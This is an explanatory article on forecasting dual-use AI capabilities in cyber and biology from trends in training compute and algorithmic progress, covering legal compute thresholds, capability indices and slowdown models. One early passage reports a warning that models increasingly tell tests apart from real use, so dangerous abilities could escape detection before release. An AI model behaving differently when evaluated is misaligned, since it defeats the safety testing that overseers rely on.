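# Using compute-based trends to forecast dual-use AI capabilities

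## What is being forecast, and from which quantities

Compute-based forecasting predicts what AI models will be able to do from trends in how much computation developers use for training and how quickly better methods get more out of that computation. Governments and AI companies want such forecasts mainly for abilities that worry them. They need to know when a model will first be able to do a given task, and when a model cheap enough for almost anyone to run will be able to do it.

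The forecasts concern dual-use capabilities, which serve legitimate work but could also cause serious harm. The standard example is finding flaws in software, because the same work by a model can help a maintainer patch a flaw or an intruder exploit it. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its model Claude Mythos, which could identify thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates a marked rise in the White House's concern about AI safety to that release.

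Biology is the other running example. Advice on why a virus will not grow in culture is useful both to a vaccine laboratory and to someone trying to make a weapon. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such a weapon. This does not establish that the models do provide such help.

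### The quantities

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations, not the number per second, used to train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 5,300 chips for ten weeks. It would take longer in practice because chips run below their rated speed during training.

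Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it runs, often counted in tokens (fragments of words) per task. A model uses more inference compute when it writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues credit writing out these steps with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

Algorithmic progress means improvement in methods and data that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. Forecasters often combine the two in a single figure, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference date. If reaching the same capability now takes a third of the compute it took at that date, a training run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute.

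Which stages of training should count toward training compute is disputed. Developers first put a model through one very large run, called pre-training, and then refine it in post-training, for example by fine-tuning it on chosen examples. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute when they wrote, and other developers may repeat it many times on the same model, which makes it impractical to measure. Yet they cite estimates that post-training can improve capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from this stage. A forecast that extrapolates only pre-training compute therefore leaves out a growing source of capability gains.

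A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, and its developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

### Four links from compute to harm

Forecasting real-world consequences from compute requires four steps, each of which must be judged on a different kind of evidence.

1. **Compute and algorithms to general capability.** The evidence here consists of public records and outside estimates of training runs, together with controlled series in which a developer trains small models by one recipe and extrapolates to a larger one. The extrapolation uses a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates performance to compute, size or data. Researchers often sum up general capability in an index, one score per model estimated from many benchmarks.
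2. **General capability to a score on dual-use tasks.** Regressions across many released models test this link, and so do repeated trials of successive models on the same cyber tasks. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* attributes the cyber strength of Claude Mythos to a broader skill, that of understanding and modifying complex software, which is the pattern a forecaster hopes for. A model that developers train only on DNA or protein sequences is a harder case, since it may be useless at everything else.
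3. **The score to what a person or an agent can do.** A high mark on questions about virology does not put a working culture in anybody's hands. Trials that compare people with and without a model measure the difference, known as uplift. Where a trial would be too slow or too dangerous, researchers ask experts for forecasts.
4. **First appearance to wide availability.** Researchers observe how long it takes for open-weight or low-cost models to match a score that only the leading models could once reach.

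Auditing the measurements matters to the whole chain because nearly every step uses test scores. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. On some tasks, performance also falls as compute rises, a trend called inverse scaling, and a forecaster has to decide whether the dual-use task in question could be one of them.

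### A date, an amount of compute, a number of actors

People who ask for a forecast may want to know when a capability will first appear, how much compute it will take to reach, or how many actors will have it. Public discussion often conflates these questions, although a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

To turn a compute requirement into a date, a forecaster must assume a growth rate. If a task needs R times today's effective compute, and effective compute multiplies by g each year, the wait in years is log R divided by log g. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year since 2010. If, for illustration, better methods contribute another factor of three, g is 12, and a task that needs 100 times today's effective compute is about 1.9 years away. If the task actually needs 1,000 times, the date moves back by about eleven months.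 If methods stop improving and g drops to 4, the original task is 3.3 years away. When growth is fast, the date is therefore less sensitive to errors in the requirement than to errors in the growth rate.

The compute requirement for a capability can also vary, since a developer can trade some training compute for inference compute. In discussing regulation, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that extra compute at the time of use might raise a model to the level of others that took far more compute to train. But it adds that performance reaches plateaus, and that a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might make poor use of most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute.

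The number of actors with a capability depends on cost, but also on decisions that compute trends don't capture. A company can suddenly extend access from a handful of actors to anyone with suitable hardware by publishing a model's parameters. Anthropic instead limited the number of actors by restricting access to Mythos.

### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have already written forecasts of this kind into law by setting compute thresholds. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal or company duties apply to a model. Whoever sets one is predicting that models become dangerous near that amount.

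The first prominent compute threshold came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the order contained two complementary definitions of a "dual-use foundation model". Developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government, describe how they protected the model's parameters, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The lower threshold makes sense if such models can be dangerous without being generally capable, a possibility that weakens the second link in the chain. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

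Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains that a developer may rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and that the Commission may designate a model below the threshold. A recital of the Act says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability and systemic risk, which is a demanding standard because many steps separate training compute from either one.

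The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The compute threshold, however, has not been updated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Maldonado's later comparison of the laws still gives the threshold as 10^25.

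California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the act in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Unlike Heim and Koessler, the legislature counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward this total. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face the heaviest duties, which include publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, but it cannot change them itself. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that legislators struck out a power for the Attorney General to adjust the scope by regulation.

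New York and Illinois have since adopted California's 10^26 figure, and a draft federal bill also uses it. No federal statute had displaced the state laws by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On 18 November, California published recommendations for more AI safety legislation, which Varona (2026) described as expansive in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

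The number of models that exceed these thresholds is hard to determine. CSIS cites the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Such a count can include only models whose compute an outsider has estimated, so it is best read as a minimum.

### Compute as a proxy for risk

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly as a first filter. Training compute tends to rise with capability, and a developer can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before the run begins. A company that rents out the chips can verify it without learning trade secrets, and a developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. Because compute also tracks cost, small firms mostly stay out of scope. They concede that capability tests and effective compute are better guides to risk, but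 regulators cannot obtain them as early or as easily. They therefore argue that a developer that crosses the threshold should have to notify regulators and test the model, and that the test results should decide which safeguards the model needs.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute is too poor a proxy to be useful. Smaller models keep overtaking larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. Better data and post-training explain much of the recent gain, and a count of training compute leaves out the compute used at inference. Researchers also have a weak record of predicting which abilities emerge at which scale, and no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Hooker proposes a threshold that is reset each year to a set percentile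 of newly released models, and an index of several measures instead of compute alone.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Parameter count differs from training compute, because a small model trained on a lot of text can use as many operations as a large model trained on little. When a newer model outperforms an older one that used more compute, the difference reflects algorithmic progress, which forecasters can measure and include. The objection about predicting particular abilities is harder to answer, and it counts against forecasts as much as against laws.

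In reply, Heim and Koessler accept that Hooker identifies relevant challenges but object that the essay misjudges the purpose of thresholds and misdescribes the rules that use them. A filter can flag some harmless models, provided that closer scrutiny follows. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models have consistently had the most training compute, so new dangers will probably appear first in the models with the most compute.

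Much of the disagreement depends on which target each side has in mind. The case for a threshold is fairly strong if the target is the first appearance of a capability, but Hooker's objection seems right if it is the number of actors who have that capability. If a capability first needs 10^26 FLOP and methods again improve threefold a year, a run of less than 10^25 FLOP will suffice a little over two years later, and neither the American nor the European threshold will cover the new model. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, the forerunner of SB 53, in 2024. The legislature conceded the point in SB 53, finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary.

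The number of models above a fixed compute threshold also grows every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. The people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice had planned for about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

It is not obvious whether a regulator should raise or lower the compute threshold. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it, since less compute now buys the same capability. Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise it: models just above the threshold may prove harmless, and cheaper compute brings in more small developers who would struggle with the paperwork. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the European Commission, propose reviewing the threshold regularly. Another study, in the Joint Research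 Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes identifying the most capable models from a weighted combination of benchmark scores. This avoids inferring capability from compute but requires a finished model to test. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large developers instead of their models, an idea that California's revenue test partly follows.

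## Records of training compute and estimates of algorithmic progress

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is of little use unless someone can work out how much compute was used to train a model. Developers can get this figure from their own logs, but many do not publish it, so outsiders usually have to estimate it.

One method estimates training compute from the model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. For each training token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate how each parameter should change. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

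An estimator who doesn't know the number of parameters or tokens can instead multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, the rated speed of a chip and the utilisation, which is the share of the rated speed that the chips actually reach. For the same model, Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 and a utilisation of about 40%. The H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second in the number format Meta used. These figures give 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% above the estimate based on parameters and tokens.

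Few models can be checked this way. For a closed model, an outsider may have to infer the number of chips from news reports, the length of the run from release dates, and the utilisation from what other companies achieve. If each guess could be off by a factor of 1.5, the product could be off by a factor of 3.4 in either direction. The formula based on parameters must count active parameters, not the total, because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any given token. The formula also covers only pre-training, so reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones, needs a separate estimate.

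At fourfold annual growth in training compute, a threefold error in a compute estimate shifts a forecast date by only nine and a half months, which a forecaster can tolerate. The error matters more to a regulator who has to decide whether a model is above or below 10^25 FLOP.

### How fast compute is growing

The usual growth rate for training compute is becoming dated. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, close to Heim and Koessler's figure. Newer data mostly describe hardware rather than training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers the largest systems up to early 2025, though its dataset includes only an estimated 10–20% of all such capacity. Epoch AI tracks chips and data centres, and its running list of findings, *Our latest work*,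 has figures for the past year.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models | 4.1× | estimate from 2024 | cited by Gundlach and colleagues |
| Performance of the leading AI supercomputers | about 2.5× | 2019 to early 2025 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| Capacity of the largest single data centre | about 3.3× | since August 2024 | Epoch AI |
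| Total capacity of all AI chips | 3.3× | since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| New capacity added each quarter | 2.5× (about 6× in 2023) | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Total computing capacity, latest year | 2.6× | to November 2026 | Epoch AI |

These rates can't all continue indefinitely. If the largest training runs grow 4.1-fold a year while the world's capacity grows 2.6-fold, the share of world capacity used by one run rises about 1.6-fold a year, or tenfold in five years. This can continue only while the share is small. Developers can also make runs last longer, but only up to a point, because a run that takes much more than a year may produce a worse model than one that starts later with better chips and methods.

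Spending by individual companies is still growing faster than total spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But much of that money pays for serving customers, and a company this large cannot keep quadrupling its spending each year for many more years by taking capacity from others.

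*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla and colleagues, 2024), from Epoch AI, makes the best-known case that growth in training compute can last until 2030. It examines four possible constraints: electric power, chip production, the supply of training data, and latency, meaning the unavoidable delays as data pass through the model and between chips. It finds that power is the tightest constraint, followed by chips, and concludes that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, and about what fourfold annual growth would produce.

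Even if continued growth in training compute is feasible, it has to be funded. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the power needs of the leading systems doubled every year and their hardware costs grew 1.9-fold. If these trends continued for five more years, the leading systems would have about 100 times the performance, but would need 32 times the power and cost 25 times as much. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. They consider it plausible that progress will slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically.

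### A single scale for capability

Forecasting capabilities from compute requires a way to measure capability. A single benchmark is a poor measure because it can distinguish between models only within a narrow range of capability. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. Strong recent models would all answer nearly every question correctly on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

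Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. They give every model m a capability C_m. Every benchmark b gets a difficulty D_b, and a slope α_b that determines how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The expected score is then

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

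The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, x is zero and the model should score 50%. Far above or below that point, the curve flattens, so models with different capabilities score nearly the same on the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the current scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

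C, D and α can't be observed directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them by finding the values that best fit 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model needs scores on only some of the benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap between models. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so they set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

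The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so any relation between the resulting scores and compute is an empirical finding rather than an artifact of the method.

A single general score loses information about a model's abilities. For benchmarks with more than 25 results, the fitted curve explains on average 71% of the variation in scores. Some of the errors are systematic. Ho and colleagues find that Anthropic's Claude models tend to do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that requires reading images. Two models with the same general score might therefore differ in the coding skills that cyber work depends on.

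Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the original paper's scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit on the original scale equals about 24 index points.

### From the index to a rate of algorithmic progress

Plotted against the logarithm of training compute, the capability scores of models fall roughly along straight lines. Ho and colleagues therefore write

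C = k × ln(F) + b,

where F is training compute in FLOP. The slope k is what a developer gains from more compute with an unchanged recipe, and b stands for the quality of the recipe. Algorithmic progress is a rise in b.

Ho and colleagues estimate k within families of models that share a recipe and differ in size. In a single regression across all models, k and b would be hard to separate, since later models have had both more compute and better methods. Three families had enough data: Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k is 0.168. They then use k to calculate b for every other model. Among frontier models, excluding those that learned from a larger model's outputs, b rose by 0.297 a year.

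If C stays fixed and b rises by 0.297, k × ln(F) must fall by 0.297, so ln(F) falls by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77. The compute needed for the same capability therefore shrinks by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP a year later.

With the same k, using ten times the compute without changing the training recipe adds 0.168 × ln(10), or 0.39 units, which is about nine points on the public index.

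The factor of 6 is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 to 50 across the three families, so their data are compatible with anything from no progress to a fiftyfold saving every year.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) |

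Underestimating k, the returns to compute, inflates the estimate of algorithmic progress in two ways. First, k is in the denominator of the exponent, so even if b still rose by 0.297 a year, a k of 0.12 would give a factor of 12. Second, a lower k raises the estimated growth in b, because b has to account for whatever part of the rise in frontier capability compute does not. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. If compute grew 4.1-fold a year, it contributed k × ln(4.1), or 1.41 × k. This leaves 0.27 units a year for algorithms with a k of 0.20 and 0.38 with a k of 0.12, close to the values in the table.

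Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) suggest a possible reason for the odd result in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3 on the same text, so extra compute went entirely into more parameters, and returns level off for the largest models. This can't be the whole explanation, since the Llama 2 models also shared the same text and their k is the highest of the three. Whitfill and colleagues estimate slower algorithmic progress, about 3.5-fold a year.

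The choice between 3.5-fold and 6-fold annual algorithmic progress matters for forecasting. Combined with fourfold annual growth in training compute, these rates give growth in effective compute of 14-fold and 24-fold a year. A task that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute would then be 2.6 or 2.2 years away. These forecasts are close because both include the same growth in training compute. For an actor whose compute does not grow, the waits would be 5.5 and 3.9 years.

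### Faster growth since 2024

The index has risen faster since developers began to release reasoning models, which are trained to write out their intermediate steps. The first, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the record score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the non-reasoning models that held the record from 2023 to early 2025. A separate Epoch AI analysis estimated from the data when growth sped up, and found that it rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year in April 2024.

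A break in a short, noisy series can easily arise by chance. When Ho and colleagues ran their own detector on artificial data that contained no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test, fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checking how well each predicted the later part. On three of four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, and reasoning models progressed two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although its data from before reasoning models covered only about a year. The three measures that sped up draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Finding software flaws may share this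 property, since an exploit either works or doesn't. Forecasters have less reason to assume the same speed-up in laboratory biology, much of which lacks this property.

Epoch AI changed the statistical method behind the index on 4 November 2026. The earlier method searched for the single best-fitting value for each model's capability, while the new Bayesian method produces a probability distribution. The index is the mean of that distribution, and Epoch AI publishes a range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the revision moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Its main benefit is better comparisons between models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than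 Claude Fable 5.1.

Five days after the revision, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174, up from Astra's 169. The trend that Epoch AI fitted to reasoning models up to June puts the expected record for that week at about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is about five months ahead of the trend and at the upper edge of the interval. Bogaart and colleagues mention a possible second acceleration, perhaps from AI systems that contribute to AI research, but note that this is one data point. The same caution applies to the months before. At the start of September, the record was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had reached in June, while the trend line had risen to 165, so a forecaster who had looked only at the summer's releases might have announced a slowdown.

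The faster growth also makes b harder to interpret. There is no sign in the records that training compute began to grow twice as fast in 2024, so in the equation C = k × ln(F) + b, the additional gains can only go into b, where they count as algorithmic progress. But Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, with substantially higher inference costs. Some of the gain counted as algorithmic progress therefore comes from inference compute, which costs money on every task. Epoch AI also notes that more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months, and that their effects can't be separated in the data.

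### Gains that depend on scale

All of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If a new architecture halves the compute needed for a large training run, it should also halve the compute needed for a small one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption experimentally.

Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) that algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If the estimate is right, removing the innovations of those years from a modern model should undo the gain. To test this with such removals, called ablations, Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser (the rule for updating parameters) or the way the model encodes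 word order. They then measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error.

Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their effects overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains would have made the modern design 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the Transformer appeared in 2017, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Even with generous allowances for untested innovations, including better data and mixtures of experts, the total gain at small scale was less than 100 times. That leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

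Experiments at different scales accounted for most of the missing efficiency. As compute rose, error fell faster in Transformers than in LSTMs, in tests of models with between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extending the fitted curves to the compute levels of 2023 gives an advantage of several hundredfold. By contrast, removing a Transformer's post-2017 improvements barely changed how fast its error fell, so those improvements save a constant proportion of compute.

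The other gain that grows with scale came from changing how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, a scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI led developers to favour very large models trained on comparatively little text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that parameters and data should grow together. The earlier approach wasted very little compute in small runs but more in large ones, and correcting it improved compute efficiency by a factor of about 3.7 at the scale of 2023 training runs.

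Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction make up 88% of that gain. The total is still short of 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5, and better data or many small improvements might explain the difference.

The study's weak point is its extrapolation. Its experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, but the total refers to runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which are many thousands of times larger. A small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the result substantially, and because hardly anyone has tried to scale LSTMs well, a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Varying the difference in slopes by 25% either way still left the share due to scale-dependent gains above half, so the finding that most of the gains depend on scale is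 more reliable than the figure of 3,360. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning.

Gundlach and colleagues show that the annual gain in algorithmic efficiency depends on the point of comparison, which affects any forecast that multiplies compute by a constant annual gain. One example is a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that get larger without any new invention. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at every scale. Their advantage over an ordinary Transformer is a constant factor of two, so the growth rate is zero.

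Suppose a task needs 100 times the effective compute of today's best model, and training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. Adding the 63% annual gain from algorithms raises growth in effective compute to 6.7-fold a year, which makes the wait 2.4 years. But today's best model is already a Transformer and gains nothing from the LSTM's decline, so if no new methods arrive, the wait is 3.3 years. If compute growth also drops to twofold a year, the wait is 3.9 years with the 63% gain and 6.6 years without it. New methods do arrive, as reasoning models showed, so the actual wait is probably between the estimates with and without the gain. Forecasters should still measure the rate of progress relative to current methods, though only a few years of data exist for that.

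If the gain is constant, small developers will follow the frontier at a fixed lag. At 6-fold annual progress, a capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP will take only 10^24 FLOP after 2.6 years. At 2.1-fold, this reduction takes 6.2 years. Gundlach and colleagues argue that small developers have gained far less from algorithms than large ones. For runs of about 10^16 FLOP, they estimate total progress at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

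A single A100 chip can perform 10^16 FLOP in about half a minute, but the small developers who matter for dual-use forecasts train models at 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP. They all use Transformers, whose advantage is already very large at that scale. The argument that small developers gain less from algorithmic progress applies to them only if future innovations also pay off mainly at the largest scales. A forecast can reasonably give them a lower annual gain than the frontier, with a wide range. Small developers can also learn from a larger model's outputs, which none of these estimates include.

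Scale-dependence also makes good ideas harder to find. A method whose advantage appears only in large runs will look mediocre in a small test, so a company with little compute might discard it.

Company safety policies once used growth in effective compute to decide when to repeat tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 called for new tests after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 set the interval at a doubling, and Google DeepMind's of May 2024 set it at a factor of six. To apply these rules, each company had to express its algorithmic progress as a single number, which is hard if that number depends on scale and on the model chosen for comparison. Companies have since moved to other triggers. OpenAI's 2025 revision applies to every frontier model that the company plans to deploy, and Anthropic's 2026 version relies on periodic risk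 reports. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now proposes that the law require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally.

### Forecasts for a slowdown in compute

If algorithmic progress depends on compute, a slowdown in compute growth reduces capability gains by more than the lost compute alone would, because it also slows algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues estimate this additional effect by forecasting the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a stated success rate. According to the research group METR, the time horizon for software tasks at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

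Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, so it grows with training compute and with better algorithms. Algorithms, in turn, improve through experiments, and experiments need compute. New ideas may get harder to find over time, but if the compute for experiments grows at a steady rate, algorithmic progress settles at a rate proportional to it. Write g for the growth rate of compute, h for that of the time horizon, r for the ratio of algorithmic progress to the growth of experimental compute, and γ for the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

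h = γ × (1 + r) × g.

The growth rates here are logarithmic, so a fall from fourfold to twofold growth a year halves the rate. If γ and r stay constant, the time horizon's growth rate also halves, and its doubling time rises from seven months to fourteen. A forecaster who assumed algorithmic progress would continue at its old rate would have predicted a much milder slowdown.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. On logarithmic axes, time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, though the line flattened somewhat at the high end. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after correcting for models trained on too little text for their size. The researchers do not regard two families as decisive evidence.

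They then applied the formula to OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. Under this projection, models would not reach 50% success on tasks that take a person a month until 2033, compared with 2029 under the simple trend. For 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after 2028, when compute grows more slowly.

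This is a useful correction to forecasts that only extend the trend line, but it rests on two assumptions that may be wrong. The first is that compute and the time horizon have both grown at constant rates. Epoch AI finds that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. If compute growth did not speed up too, something other than training and experimental compute can change the pace. The second assumption is that compute, not labour, limits research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems do the research and improve algorithms ever faster on the same chips. If AI systems can replace scarce researchers, a slowdown in compute will cause a shorter delay than the model predicts. The slowdown is not expected until about 2028, so the prediction can't be tested yet.

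On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Using its model of AI progress, the forecasting group AI Futures Project produced a median estimate that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland writes that the group thinks this is slightly too low.

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic postponed one training run and did not stop its research. In terms of Whitfill's equation, experiments continue, algorithms keep improving, and the growth rate of compute barely changes, so the run can use the better methods found during the delay. By contrast, the spending plan that Whitfill and colleagues examined lowers growth in all research compute for years.

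How a company uses its finished models seems to matter more. Amodei has also committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that maintaining this wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes for legislation, Lifland's estimates rise to about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These medians come from wide distributions and depend on a model in which AI systems contribute heavily to their own improvement, a process that Whitfill and colleagues exclude.

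## Regressions from general capability to cyber and biology scores

Even an accurate forecast of general capability would be of little use for predicting cyber or biology capabilities if models with the same general score differed widely in them. Researchers can check this without training any models, because developers and outside testers have published scores for hundreds of released models. They fit a regression, a formula that predicts a model's cyber or biology score from its general score, and measure how far the actual scores are from the predictions.

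### Observational scaling laws

Few researchers can afford to train the series of models that an ordinary scaling law requires, and public model families usually contain only three to five models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead proposed fitting a formula, called an observational scaling law, to about 100 existing models from many developers.

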